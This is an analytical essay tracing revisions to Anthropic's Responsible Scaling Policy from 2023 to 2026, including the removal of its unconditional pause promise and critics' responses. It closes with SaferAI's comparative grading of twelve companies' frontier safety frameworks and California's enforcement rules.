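Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that this version already contained the promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready.

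Siméon Campos, who runs SaferAI, criticized the approach a month later in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He argued that the levels were too vaguely defined and that Anthropic should have started by stating how much risk it would tolerate, as other dangerous industries do. Without such a limit, nobody can tell whether a revised safeguard is still strong enough.

The policy has changed many times since. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes most of the changes easy to trace.

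| Version | Loosened or removed | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests specified in advance, a fixed safety margin and a three-month limit between tests | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on abilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A promise to define tests for the next level before reaching it | A threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes |
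| 2.2, May 2025 | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, at the level of security then planned | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to pause whatever competitors do | Regular risk reports, public safety goals and promises that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Access to fully unredacted risk reports for all regular staff (now at least 200 people) | A trust's power to request outside review; public notice of redactions |

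Anthropic changed some of its rules after breaking them. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late. It also admits that its tests in one area weren't designed to show the required margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in effective computation. Version 2.0 of the policy extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

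Anthropic's reasons were plausible. Its staff had used the three days to improve the tests, and nobody knew how to predict a sixfold margin reliably. But a fixed deadline makes a breach easy to detect, even one of three days. The new requirement to match the efforts that attackers are expected to make is probably closer to what matters, though violations are much harder to detect. SaferAI called version 2.0 a step backwards for this reason.

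The timing of version 2.2 also looks convenient. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before announcing that it was applying the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It argued that the main danger was many people getting around the model's restrictions, and that the few employees able to steal a model had little effect on it. That may be right, but a company that had set a tolerable level of risk in advance could have shown how little the exclusion added to the risk.

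Version 3.0 made the largest change. It removed the original commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful developer can no longer do useful safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

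Anthropic's two new promises to delay depend on its competitors. It will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that all those with such models can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. The second promise is easy to escape because every such competitor must meet the condition. If there were five and each had an independent 80% chance of meeting it, the chance that all five would do so is only 33%.

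Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise from an AI company worthless. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers didn't adopt similar limits. Critics answer that people had reasonably understood the promise to pause as unconditional. Either way, if a company can rewrite its promise, the promise is only as strong as the company's reluctance to be seen rewriting it. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, which the policy did not require.

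In return, version 3.0 contains something closer to a risk model. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report that assesses the overall risk from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and another company officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The extra check is sensible because Koessler and colleagues warned that every developer could use that argument to excuse its own recklessness.

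Outside review is compulsory only if the trust requests it, or if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has passed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic revised the definition of that threshold in July, which affects when review is required. One test measures overall progress, so a model would not pass it if AI tools doubled the pace of research while progress from other causes fell by half. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. A model can also pass the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost.

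### Scoring the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI graded the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by copying one another.

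Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and often used "may consider" even for steps as serious as pausing. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened. They note that without a changelog and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

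The scores partly measure agreement with SaferAI, which designed the risk management framework behind the criteria. They are also based on what companies promised, not what the companies did, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. They predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which drops a firm promise that SaferAI values and adds the kind of overall risk assessment SaferAI had asked for.

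Stelling and colleagues point out that California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, though it does not require the justification to be good.
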